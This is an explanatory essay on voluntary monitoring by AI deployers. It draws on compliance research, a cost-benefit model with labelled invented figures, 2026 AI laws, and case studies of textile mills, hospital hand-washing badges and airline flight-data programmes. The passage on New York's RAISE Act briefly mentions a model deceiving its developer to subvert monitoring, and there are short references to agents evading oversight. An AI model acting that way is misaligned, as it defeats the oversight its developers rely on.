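# Voluntary monitoring by AI deployers: when self-interest sustains it and when it fails

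## Why an organisation would monitor itself without being made to

Organisations that run artificial-intelligence (AI) systems usually monitor them to some extent. A retailer stores what its customer-service chatbot tells shoppers. A hospital compares a prediction tool's warnings with what later happened to the patients. An AI company reviews the commands run on its servers by its own coding agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The law requires some of this monitoring, but much of it happens anyway because it benefits the organisation. A retailer loses money when its chatbot invents a refund policy, and an AI company loses a day's work when an agent deletes the wrong database.

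Governments rely partly on self-interest. In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, the California Legislature wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Frontier developers are the companies that train these models. Whether self-interest is reliable enough for this is an old question outside AI. Mills, airlines, chemical plants and banks have all monitored themselves, some much better than others.

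### Terms, and three acts that people confuse

A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use. This includes a developer that runs its own models in-house. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, which it defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it.

Monitoring means continually collecting and reviewing records of what a system, its users or a workforce does, so that someone can act on them. This excludes a one-off test before launch and an archive that nobody opens. Coverage is the share of an organisation's relevant activity that its monitoring captures.

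Voluntary compliance means following a monitoring rule or norm when there is no prospect of a penalty for ignoring it. One reason to comply is operational interest, a gain to the organisation's own running such as fewer faults, less downtime, lower costs or protected property. But a monitoring finding can also create exposure, which is legal, regulatory or reputational risk for the organisation that holds it. For example, a bank may find that its loan model is turning down sound applicants from one district. The finding is useful to the bank, but a court may later ask when the bank learned of the problem. The refused applicants suffer an external harm, which is damage that falls on people outside the organisation and that the organisation does not pay for.

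Saying that the bank "monitors its AI" could mean that it records the model's decisions, that it acts on those records by retraining the model or reopening refused applications, or that it reports to a regulator, an outside assessor, the applicants or the public. Recording mostly requires storage. Acting requires engineers, and sometimes a manager willing to take a profitable product offline, but it produces most of the operational gain, because recording a fault does not fix it. Reporting to outsiders brings the bank little that it does not already have, and instead benefits the applicants and any other bank that uses the same model. A firm acting in its own interest can therefore be thorough about recording and repair and still tell outsiders nothing. For example, an AI company might have a second model read the reasoning that its agents write as they work, a practice known as chain-of-thought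 monitoring, and keep every finding to itself.

### Fear, duty and the neighbours

Researchers on regulation have studied why firms follow rules mostly by looking at pollution. In a 2001 study of Danish farmers and environmental rules, the political scientists Søren Winter and Peter May separated three motives. A farmer with a calculated motive weighs the cost of complying against the chance and size of a penalty. A normative motive is a sense of duty, or agreement with the rule. A social motive is the wish for approval from people whose opinion counts, such as inspectors and other farmers. Winter and May found that the normative and social motives mattered about as much as the calculated one. Whether the farmers knew what the rules were also mattered a great deal.

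May (2005), in *Regulation and Compliance Motivations*, compared enforcing mandatory water-quality requirements with a voluntary approach, in which government only draws firms' attention to a possible harm and helps them deal with it. Enforcement worked better than the voluntary approach alone. Fear of penalties and a sense of duty both moved firms to act, and inspections, reputation among peers and attitudes towards government helped to explain how strongly firms felt each. May also cites earlier studies, which found that some firms joined voluntary programmes out of civic duty, for good publicity, to stand out in the market, or because they feared stricter regulation. The last motive is hard to call voluntary, because a firm that monitors itself to head off a law is responding to the prospect of a penalty, even though it faces none today.

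*Shades of Green* (2003), by Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, took the social motive furthest. It compared 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, some of which had cut pollution below the legal limit. The book argues that a mill must satisfy its regulator, its owners and lenders, who expect a return, and its neighbours, environmental groups and the wider public, whose tolerance is limited. It calls the public's tolerance the mill's "social licence". Mills went beyond the legal minimum where public pressure was strong and managers took it seriously, though the need for profit limited what they would spend.

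A pulp mill smells and can discolour a river, so people downstream notice when its pollution gets worse without reading a report. Outsiders have no comparable way to notice problems with much AI use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that a released product generates user reports, outside research and press coverage, while a model used only inside its developer generates none of these unless the company chooses to talk. If this is right, the social motive will be weakest for monitoring internal use, which will then depend mostly on calculation and the staff's sense of duty.

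Regulators can strengthen these motives to some extent. Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, in *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, reviewed 35 studies and found mixed results for sanctions and better ones for inspections. Reflective motives, such as a belief that compliance matters, had more effect than automatic ones, such as fear of punishment. However, 22 of the studies took place only in the United States, and 24 measured only obedience to existing rules. No rule requires most voluntary monitoring, so the findings apply to it only loosely.

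### The firm's choice in symbols

Calculation is the motive that economists can express mathematically. Let *x* be a deployer's monitoring coverage, from 0 (it sees nothing) to 1 (it sees everything). *B(x)* is the deployer's own gain from monitoring. *C(x)* is the cost of running it, including storage, reviewers and the delay when work waits for a check. *E(x)* is the exposure the findings create, and *H(x)* is the external harm monitoring prevents.

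The firm picks the coverage that makes *B(x) − C(x) − E(x)* as large as possible. With a prime for the change that a little more coverage brings, it stops where

*B′(x) = C′(x) + E′(x)*

In words, the firm keeps extending its monitoring until the last bit of coverage brings in just as much as it costs in running expenses and exposure together. For society as a whole the stopping point is

*B′(x) + H′(x) = C′(x)*

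Society's costs include external harm, because someone bears it, but not exposure, because a fine or damages payment only moves money from the firm to someone else. Lawyers' time is a real cost, and a stricter account would include it. The firm therefore monitors less than would be best for society, both because it ignores the benefit to others and because it counts a transfer as a cost.

Suppose, using invented figures in millions of dollars a year, that *B′ = 9 − 6x*, *C′ = 3 + 4x*, *E′ = 2* and *H′ = 3*. The benefit of extra coverage falls as *x* rises because the firm starts with the systems that fail most often. The first percentage point of coverage saves the firm about $90,000 in faults, costs about $30,000 to run, adds $20,000 of exposure and spares outsiders $30,000 of harm. The firm chooses the coverage that solves *9 − 6x = 3 + 4x + 2*, which is 40 per cent. The best level for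 society solves *9 − 6x + 3 = 3 + 4x*, which is 90 per cent.

At 40 per cent, the firm gains a net $0.8 million a year from monitoring. At 90 per cent, it would be $0.45 million worse off than if it did not monitor at all, although society's net gain would be $1.25 million larger than at 40 per cent. Appeals to self-interest will not move the firm to 90 per cent, even if it calculates its interests correctly.

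| Invented case | Firm's choice | Social optimum | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 90% | 50 |
| Exposure doubles (*E′* from 2 to 4) | 20% | 90% | 70 |
| Delay adds 2 to marginal cost | 20% | 70% | 50 |
| Exposure disappears (*E′* = 0) | 60% | 90% | 30 |

To the firm, higher exposure and longer delays look the same, and either one halves coverage to 20 per cent. But slower work is a real loss, so longer delays also lower the socially optimal level of coverage, and some reduction in monitoring is the right response. Higher exposure reduces the firm's coverage without changing the social optimum. An outsider who saw coverage halve could not tell from the drop alone which had happened.

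The last row matters for policy because a promise never to use monitoring findings against the firm would raise coverage only from 40 to 60 per cent. The remaining 30 points of the gap reflect harm to outsiders. Closing that part takes a rule that requires the coverage, or one that makes the firm pay for the harm whether or not its own records reveal it.

Monitoring can also reduce a firm's exposure, because records sometimes clear the firm by showing that its system worked as designed or that staff reacted within minutes. *E′* is then negative, and the firm monitors more than its operations alone would justify. Whether records mostly help or hurt firms depends on how courts and regulators use them, which legislatures can change.

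### Does the firm know what monitoring is worth?

All this assumes that managers know *B*, which Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde doubted. In a 1995 article on environmental rules and competitiveness, they argued that well-designed rules can prompt innovations whose benefits offset the cost of compliance and sometimes exceed it. They saw pollution as often being wasted material, and argued that managers with limited time and information overlook the possible savings until a rule makes them look. They also argued that a rule that only requires firms to gather information, such as the American requirement to publish releases of toxic chemicals, can alert managers to waste they had not noticed.

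The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. They argued that profit-seeking firms would already have made such savings if they were available, and that a regulator is unlikely to know a plant better than the people who run it. They granted that individual success stories exist, but argued that the savings covered only a small part of the cost of environmental regulation and that the case for regulation should rest on the cleaner environment.

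Suppose the invented firm's true marginal benefit is *11 − 6x* but its managers believe it is *9 − 6x*. They stop at 40 per cent, although 60 would serve the firm best. A rule that required 60 would leave the firm $0.2 million a year better off than staying at 40, while a rule that required 90 would leave it $0.25 million a year worse off. Porter and van der Linde can therefore be right about the increase from 40 to 60 per cent, and their critics can be right about any increase beyond that.

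Monitoring seems to fit the Porter argument better than most pollution control does, because a firm that has never monitored its activity does not know what it would find. The critics can reply that a manager could find out by monitoring a twentieth of the activity for a month and extrapolating. That works for common faults, but the sample will most likely miss rare and severe ones, and the manager will conclude that there is little to find.

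Research on compliance management systems gives a rough idea of how much self-monitoring achieves. These systems are internal routines for listing a firm's legal duties, assigning each to someone, tracking progress and correcting lapses. *Compliance Management Systems* (2021) reviews studies of them and of related programmes for risk management and ethics. Firms with certain types of system had fewer violations and handled risk better, but the effects were rather modest. Large organisations also needed the right managerial attitudes, culture and information technology. Firms that choose to adopt such a system may already have been more careful, so even the modest difference could overstate the system's effect.

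### Which arguments win managers' support

Inside AI companies, people who want more monitoring have to persuade someone to pay for it. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners who work on "responsible AI", which covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety work, including the monitoring of systems in use. Practitioners increasingly document model failures and incidents that users report, and in some firms documentation for continuous evaluation now counts towards staff performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the studies mention that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups found it harder than large firms to spare staff for it.

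Deng and colleagues identify four arguments that practitioners use to win support from teams and leaders: better tools can reduce the effort the work takes, the work improves profit and reputation in the long run, customers want it, and regulation requires it or soon will. In the model, the first argument lowers *C*, the next two raise *B*, and the last adds a penalty for not doing the work. None of the four depends on *H*, the harm to outsiders, except where customers or regulators already make that harm matter to the firm.

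Some of these arguments hold up better than others. Customer demand worked when it was concrete. For example, efforts to make models explainable gained ground once particular customers visibly asked for them. The threat of regulation carried most weight in companies that already had legal and compliance departments. Practitioners often appealed to long-term profit, but many also said this tended to produce surface compliance, and some companies applied ethical practices only where these suited the business. An early study in the collection describes organisations telling staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of searching for harmful bias. A firm that gives this instruction will monitor for scandal, which only partly overlaps with monitoring for harm.

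Most of this evidence is what practitioners told interviewers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore a good guide to which arguments people inside these companies find persuasive, but interviews can hardly establish how much monitoring each argument led to.

### When the deployer depends on a vendor

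Many deployers buy their AI from another company, whose choices affect how much they gain from monitoring. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this relationship in two steps. The vendor first decides how open to inspection its product will be and how much effort to put into reducing harm, and the deployer then decides how much to monitor. Evidence of a fault helps the deployer only if the deployer can recover some of its losses or credibly threaten to leave. The recoverable share is *δ/(1 + s)*, where *δ* is the share that a deployer free to leave could recover and *s* is the cost of switching vendors. As the deployer builds its work around one product, *s* rises, so evidence of a fault becomes less useful and the deployer monitors less. The deployer monitors more when it bears more of the harm itself.

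The vendor can foresee all this, so it makes its product only as open to inspection as buyers' minimum requirements demand and spends less on reducing harm than society would want. In an illustrative calculation, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 raises the deployer's monitoring from 0.03 to 0.10 and lowers the chance of harm from 0.37 to 0.27. Adding strong independent audits reduces the chance of harm to zero, and the deployer then stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find. Burnat and Davidson did not fit these numbers to data, so only the directions of the effects apply beyond the example. Their model extends the single-firm model by making *B* depend on a deployer's power to act on what it finds, so a hospital that cannot change supplier has less reason to monitor.

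Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check*, get a compatible result from a game of many rounds in which users can pay to check on developers, and developers can save money by skimping on safety. They treat trust as checking less often. In the long run, systems become both safe and widely used only if the penalty for unsafe conduct exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is cheap enough for users to keep doing it at least occasionally. If users trust completely, developers drift towards unsafe products that everyone keeps using.

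### What the law requires in late 2026

The law supplies some of the missing incentive, mainly for companies that train the largest models. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor their operation and keep the logs for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and developers of the riskiest of these must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 took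 effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and, as the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires registration and incident reports within 72 hours. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

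Most monitoring of internal use remains voluntary. Both state laws require a large developer to submit quarterly summaries and to have a framework that covers the risks of using its models in-house, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Neither specifies how much of the models' activity the company must record or who must review it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report due at deployment does not cover a model that stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper add that neither state law defines the "extensive" internal use that is supposed to trigger a review, and that regulators cannot independently check the summaries they receive. They think the EU Act probably covers internal use, but it too requires detailed reports on a model only when the model goes on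 the market. Illinois will require independent audits of compliance from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Otherwise, outsiders depend on company policy and on promises such as those AI companies made at the White House in 2023. The developer duties in both state laws do not apply to a retailer or hospital that only buys an AI tool.

Some of the new duties also increase a developer's legal exposure if it monitors. New York's 72-hour clock starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has happened, or learns enough to believe so on reasonable grounds, so a developer that monitors less starts the clock later or not at all. Large developers also face penalties for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less monitoring. One of the incidents the Act lists is a model deceiving its developer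 to subvert the developer's monitoring, outside a test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A company will rarely notice this without monitoring its own models extensively, and the Act lets the company decide how extensively to monitor.

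## Indian textile mills and hospital hand-washing: does useful monitoring last?

If Porter and van der Linde were right that managers overlook monitoring that would pay for itself, an outsider who shows them how to do it should raise their profits. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested this from 2008 in cotton-weaving mills near Mumbai. They gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared the results with a control group (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013).

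Self-interest should sustain monitoring more easily in a weaving mill than almost anywhere else. A mill is unlikely to be sued over its own log of broken threads and stopped looms, and nearly all the benefit of reading the log stays inside the firm. In the private-benefit model, *E* and *H* are close to zero, so the owner only has to compare the savings with the running cost.

### Twenty-eight plants near Mumbai

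The experiment covered 17 family-owned firms with 28 plants. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) report in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, their later paper on the same mills, that the average firm had about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales. That put the firms among the largest 1 per cent of Indian manufacturers, but much of their cloth came off the looms with oil stains, broken threads or the wrong colours. Checking and mending took up 19 per cent of the factory workforce, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action.

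Consultants from an international consultancy spent a month in each of 20 plants, assessed how it was run and gave its managers recommendations. In 14 of these plants, owned by 11 of the textile firms, they stayed another four months to help managers carry out the recommendations. The other six plants, owned by the remaining six firms, were the control group and received only the first month of consulting.

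The recommendations drew on 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Many were forms of monitoring, such as recording defects by type, logging why looms stopped, tracking yarn stock and reviewing the records daily. The non-monitoring practices included routine maintenance, keeping the factory floor clear and paying bonuses for good work.

Before the consultants came, 93 per cent of the treated plants already recorded defects, often on paper, but they made little use of the records. Only 29 per cent reviewed defects daily or by type, and none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them.

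By August 2010 the treated plants had raised their use of the 38 practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points in the control plants. Average use did not change in more than 100 other mills in the area. Defects in the treated plants fell by about half and output rose by 9.4 per cent. Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, capital and materials, rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The economists estimated that these changes added $325,000 a year to each plant's profit, roughly doubling it.

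The economists assigned the consulting at random, so they could attribute these gains to it with some confidence. It is less clear how much of the gains came from monitoring, because the treated plants also serviced their looms more regularly and changed how they paid people, and the experiment tested all the changes together.

### Why the owners had not done it already

The owners' reasons for not adopting a practice depended on how common it was. Bloom and Patnaik (2018) report in *Management practices and productivity in India* that owners knew of simple practices, such as measuring defects, but did not believe these would raise profits. They said their quality was as good as other local firms', so they saw no need for a quality-control process. Many had never heard of less common practices, such as daily factory meetings or rules for how much stock to hold.

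Results from the control plants suggest that managers held back more because they doubted the practices would help than because they didn't know about them. These plants too had a month of diagnosis and a list of recommendations, yet they adopted less than a third as much as the treated plants. Directors of the treated firms were also sceptical at first, but the consultants often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and extended them once the results were visible. Published guidance on monitoring an AI system resembles what the control plants received, and is likely to change about as little.

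The owners could probably have afforded most of the monitoring. The plants already kept the defect sheets, and reviewing them daily takes little of a manager's time compared with an estimated profit gain of $325,000 a year. The experiment could not show how many owners would have paid the consultants' fees, because it waived them. In later years the treated firms hired more consultants than the control firms, though these were local advisers who charged less than the international firm.

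Bloom and Patnaik explain that badly run mills could waste money and survive because competition was weak. High tariffs kept imports out, and a lack of outside finance discouraged new entrants. Well-run firms could not expand much either, because owners trusted only close male relatives to make decisions. The number of male family members explained more than three times as much of the variation in firm size as management practices did. Owners of badly run mills had not improved them because of ignorance and disbelief.

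This account has weaker support than the claim that the practices were profitable. Random assignment established the profitability, but the account relies largely on what owners told the consultants, and IPA calls it speculative. Still, the profitability result favours Porter and van der Linde over critics who expected profit-seeking firms to have found such savings already.

### What remained after eight years

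In January 2017 the economists went back with the same consulting firm. All 17 firms agreed to take part, although one was closing after its owner's death. The treated plants had increased their use of the practices from 25 per cent in 2008 to 60 per cent in 2011, but by 2017 it had fallen to 46 per cent, a loss of 40 per cent of the gain. The control plants had lost two-thirds of their smaller gain. The abstract of the journal version, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), gives a larger loss for the treated plants, about half of the practices they had adopted.

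This was better than the researchers and consultants had predicted. After adjusting for each plant's starting point, the researchers estimated that treated plants still used about 20 percentage points more of the practices than control plants, about the same lead as in 2011. But every treated plant used fewer of the practices than it had in 2011. None showed the continuous improvement that admirers of Toyota's factories describe, in which each measurement prompts the next improvement.

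There were large differences between practices that the averages don't show. The table shows the percentage of the treated firms' plants that used each practice, including plants where the consultants had not worked.

| Practice | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record defects by type | 25 | 85 | 95 |
| Review defects daily | 30 | 100 | 50 |
| Analyse defect data and plan action | 5 | 70 | 30 |
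| Record loom downtime | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Review reasons for downtime daily | 45 | 90 | 85 |
| Analyse downtime fortnightly and plan action | 5 | 65 | 60 |
| Check yarn stock at least weekly | 28 | 83 | 56 |
| Display written weaving procedures | 10 | 45 | 0 |

The mills kept recording and reviewing downtime, but for defects they kept the recording and dropped much of the reviewing. Bloom and colleagues observe that the surviving daily routines were those most closely tied to keeping machines running, and presume that managers saw little value in the ones they dropped. Neglecting the defect records may do less harm on any given day, because workers can mend a flaw in the cloth later, while a stopped loom produces nothing until someone fixes it.

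The mills may also have been right to cut back on the daily defect review, since with half as many defects there was less to discuss and a weekly review might have been enough. But a firm that reviews its records less often as faults become rarer will also be slower to notice a rare, severe fault. In a mill that delay means some spoiled cloth, but in other industries it can cause much more serious harm.

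The reasons mills gave for dropping practices mostly had little to do with whether the practices were worth having. Counting each practice in each plant separately, the economists found that 16.7 per cent had lapsed in the treated plants since 2011. Directors and managers attributed 9.9 percentage points to the arrival of a new plant manager and 3.9 to directors having less time for the plant, often because of other businesses. Only 2.9 points came from a decision that the practice was not worth having. In the control plants, which had adopted fewer practices to begin with, such decisions accounted for about half of the lapses.

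The interviews alone would be weak evidence, because it is easy to blame a manager who has left. But the adoption data support what the interviewees said, since treated plants with a new manager dropped more practices than treated plants that kept theirs. Practices that few mills had used before the experiment were also more likely to be dropped, perhaps because new managers would not have seen them elsewhere.

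The practices spread within firms but hardly at all between them. Directors copied them from the treated plants to their other plants, which used 47 per cent of the practices by 2017. The economists found no case of a control firm learning from a treated one, even though the estimated gain was large enough to double a plant's profit.

All these figures warrant caution. Seventeen firms is a small sample, as the economists stress. The consulting firm that introduced the practices also scored them, in both periods. And in 2017 the economists could not afford to collect detailed output data, so they extrapolated from the number of looms per employee to estimate that workers in treated firms were 35 per cent more productive.

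### Badges on hospital wards

A nurse who skips the hand sanitiser saves a few seconds but may give a patient an infection. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017), Staats, Dai and colleagues studied what happened when hospitals began to track hand hygiene electronically. They say compliance with hand-hygiene rules is often below 50 per cent.

The data came from Proventix, a company that sells a tracking system. Caregivers wore radio badges, and sensors recorded when they entered a patient's room and whether they used the dispenser there. Managers could see each person's record. The study covered about 20 million occasions for hand-washing between 2010 and 2013, among more than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units at 42 hospitals.

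Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) explained in a conference abstract that the units switched on the badges at different dates over three years. This let the researchers separate the effect of the badges from a general trend or a public campaign, even though nobody had assigned the badges at random. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 times per bed per day at launch, while workers without badges did not change their habits. Compliance rose from about 40 to about 55 per cent on average, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016), though it did not rise in 16 of the 71 units.

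The badges helped more in units where staff already washed their hands more often. Monitoring seems to have strengthened existing good habits, but it did less for the wards that most needed it.

Dispenser use rose until the 20th month and then declined. After three years it had returned to the level of the first month, which was still well above where it had started. Dai, quoted in WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, warned managers not to "monitor and forget". But the researchers did not know what managers did with the badge data, so they could not test whether active managers would have prevented the decline.

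Some of the decline may also reflect how staff felt about the system. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes an intensive care unit in Jerusalem that welcomed a similar product and later removed it. About three-quarters of the staff who answered a questionnaire complained that it was inaccurate. Checks supported the complaint. Over 44 hours, a human observer counted 613 occasions for hand-washing and the system counted 372. Levin and colleagues also cite a test of the Proventix system itself, which was 88.5 per cent accurate in a simulation and 50 per cent accurate in real clinical work. Errors of that size make the compliance percentages doubtful. The count of dispenser uses is more reliable, because it does not depend on matching each use to a person and a room.

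People, unlike machines, also react to being monitored. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that sensors in a São Paulo intensive care unit recorded compliance of 70.6 per cent when human observers were present and 40.3 per cent when they were not. Being watched itself raised compliance. A loom breaks down just as often whether or not anyone logs it, so the mill's log is useful only if someone acts on it. A company that tracks how its staff use a chatbot should therefore expect something like the hospital pattern, while one that logs the chatbot's errors is more like the mills.

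### When the badges came off

A few hospitals stopped using the badges but left the dispenser counters running, so the researchers could keep measuring hand-washing. It fell below its level before the badges, though the size of the drop is uncertain. RFID Journal gives compliance of about 46 per cent before the badges and 44 per cent after them, while UCLA Anderson Review reports a fall from 35 to 28.4 dispenser uses per bed per day, nearly a fifth.

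Dai suggests "crowding out" as the explanation: caregivers with badges came to wash their hands because someone was checking, no longer out of concern for patients, and had neither motive once the checking stopped. Staff may instead have concluded that management no longer cared. Dai said the data could not show what caregivers were thinking. Only a few units stopped using the badges, nine by the researchers' 2015 count and 12 by RFID Journal's, and they stopped by choice. A hospital that cancels its badges may also be cutting back on training or staff in the same months, which would lower compliance too. The evidence that the badges raised hand-washing is much stronger than the evidence that removing them left it worse than before.

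Some gains last, however. *Multimodal Assessment of Hand Hygiene Quality* (2026) tested a method that showed staff within seconds which parts of their hands they had missed. A measure of residue on their hands fell by 24 per cent, and the improvement lasted after the feedback ended. The study had no control group, but its result fits the idea that people retain a skill better than a habit that depends on someone checking.

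The hospitals that dropped the badges typically did so after about a year, when budgets tended to run out, according to RFID Journal. In the average unit, the benefit would not peak for another eight months. Cost remains a major barrier to electronic systems, according to *Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff* (2026), but it cannot fully explain what happened at Medicover Hospital, where the study took place. From 2022 to 2024, the hospital had neither badges nor observers. It tracked how much hand rub it used, but nobody analysed the figures or passed them on to the staff.

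## Airlines: flight-data monitoring and voluntary safety reports

Unlike a weaving mill's log of broken threads, an airline's flight records can be used against the airline or its pilots. They can show that a particular captain came in to land too fast, which might lead to the captain losing their licence or, after a crash, help the other side in a lawsuit. For about thirty years, American airlines, pilots' unions and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), have bargained over who may see these records and for what purpose.

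This bargaining produced two voluntary programmes. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) collects data from aircraft, and the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) collects admissions from employees. Flight data show what an aircraft did, while crew reports are more likely to explain why, according to *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

### From the recorder to the review team

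FOQA usually starts with a quick access recorder, which airline staff can copy data from far more easily than from the crash-proof "black box". The FAA's guidance to airlines, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), says some models can store more than 2,000 different measurements, such as heading, altitude and throttle setting. They take most readings once a second.

On the ground, software compares each flight with limits the airline has set, such as a maximum descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute on approach. It flags any breach as an "exceedance". A team of airline staff and pilots' representatives then checks whether the exceedance indicates a safety problem. For example, an aircraft that switches to a parallel runway late in its approach will stray from the guidance beam for a good reason.

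The software hides anything that would identify the crew. One team member, the gatekeeper, can recover the names for a limited time. The gatekeeper is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union. If the team needs to know more about a flight, the gatekeeper normally contacts the pilot, and nobody else may do so without the gatekeeper's consent. In the agreements GAO examined, airlines generally promised to remove identities as soon as possible, usually within seven days.

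Patterns across flights matter more than single flights. One airline found that its aircraft descended too steeply much more often at one runway than at others. Air traffic control was keeping them too high until late in the approach, the airline discovered, and the FAA changed the procedure. Another airline recorded more exceedances when its pilots flew by sight than when they flew by instruments, so its training managers reconsidered how much training time to give each.

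### What the airline gains

British Airways began analysing routine flight data in 1962. By 1997 about 33 foreign airlines had flight-data monitoring programmes, known in the US as FOQA, but only four American airlines did. In 1995 the FAA had started a $5.5 million demonstration project, buying recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines. It chose not to make FOQA compulsory because the project's manager expected a mandate to stifle innovation and lead airlines to do only the minimum required. The FAA still described the programme as voluntary in 2026.

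A contractor working for the FAA estimated what a programme would cost and save an airline each year, in the prices of the time:

| Aircraft in the programme | Cost | Fuel and engine savings | Accident savings | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $483,500 | $445,800 | $49,500 | $11,800 |
| 50 | $759,000 | $1,486,000 | $165,000 | $892,000 |
| 100 | $1,267,000 | $2,972,000 | $330,000 | $2,035,000 |

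Avoided accidents account for a tenth of the savings. An airline with 100 aircraft in the programme would make money from it even without preventing a crash, because better engine data would help the airline burn less fuel and skip unnecessary overhauls. Without the accident savings, an airline with 15 aircraft would lose about $38,000 a year on the programme. Most of the programme's costs are salaries, which a small airline can't spread over many aircraft.

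GAO called these numbers preliminary and could not verify them. The contractor assumed savings of 0.5 per cent on fuel and 1 per cent on engine maintenance after talking to one airline in the project, and the 1 per cent cut in accident costs was hypothetical. Still, airlines gave similar reasons for using FOQA. Before FOQA, they had relied largely on a pilot's impression of a hard landing to decide whether to inspect the aircraft, whereas the recorder measures the force.

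The operating gain seems to matter, because airlines showed little interest in an earlier scheme that offered less of it. In 1987, and again in 1990, the FAA invited airlines to audit themselves and disclose their own violations. The airlines doubted that the benefits exceeded the costs, and by September 1991 only 96 of 3,031 eligible airlines had disclosed anything. GAO found in 1992 that only one of the ten airlines it visited met the self-audit guidelines or planned to.

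### Who may use the data

Airlines and pilots hesitated over FOQA despite the fuel savings it offered. They told GAO that the FAA or the airline might use the data to punish pilots, that journalists might obtain the data through freedom-of-information requests, and that lawyers might demand it in lawsuits.

The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using flight-monitoring data in enforcement against an airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The protection covers only programmes that the FAA has approved, and the airline must give the FAA aggregate data in return. As of 1997, airlines had handed over no data, and FAA staff could only look at trends on the airline's premises.

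That rule does not stop airlines from disciplining their own pilots, so unions negotiated a separate agreement with each airline. A 1996 law limited the press's access by barring the FAA from disclosing voluntarily provided safety information if disclosure would discourage people from providing it.

Airlines still risked having to release their ASAP reports in lawsuits. In litigation over a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court gave American Airlines' ASAP records limited protection, which a plaintiff could overcome by showing enough need. Comair, a regional airline, fared worse after one of its jets crashed while trying to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, killing 49 people. A judge upheld an order to release Comair's ASAP reports, reasoning that Congress could have passed a law protecting them but had not, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding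 ASAP* (2009).

### Confessing to a committee

A pilot who mishears an instruction and corrects the mistake within seconds may leave nothing for the FOQA software to flag, but ASAP gives the pilot a reason to report it. American Airlines started the first ASAP programme in 1994. By the end of 2008, more than 70 operators ran nearly 170 programmes, which covered mechanics, dispatchers and flight attendants as well as pilots.

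The employee sends a report to the airline's ASAP manager, who passes it to a committee with one member each from the airline's management, the union and the FAA. The committee first decides whether to accept it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) tells committees to check for crime, drugs, alcohol and deliberate falsification, which disqualify a report. Members decide by consensus, which means each can accept the result, even if it is nobody's first choice. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides alone.

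Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, and the airline may not use the report as grounds for discipline. The employee loses this protection if they do not complete any training or counselling the committee prescribes. The committee can also recommend changes to the airline's procedures, such as rewriting a bad checklist, but the airline may decline them as long as the ASAP manager records why.

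### Four airlines where the pilots' programme lapsed

In the 2000s an ASAP agreement expired every two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. Delta's pilots left theirs in December 2006. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, traces their departure to discipline. Delta had ordered check rides, which are tests of flying skill, for some pilots who had filed reports. According to Delta's managers, the union thought the airline should not even interview those pilots.

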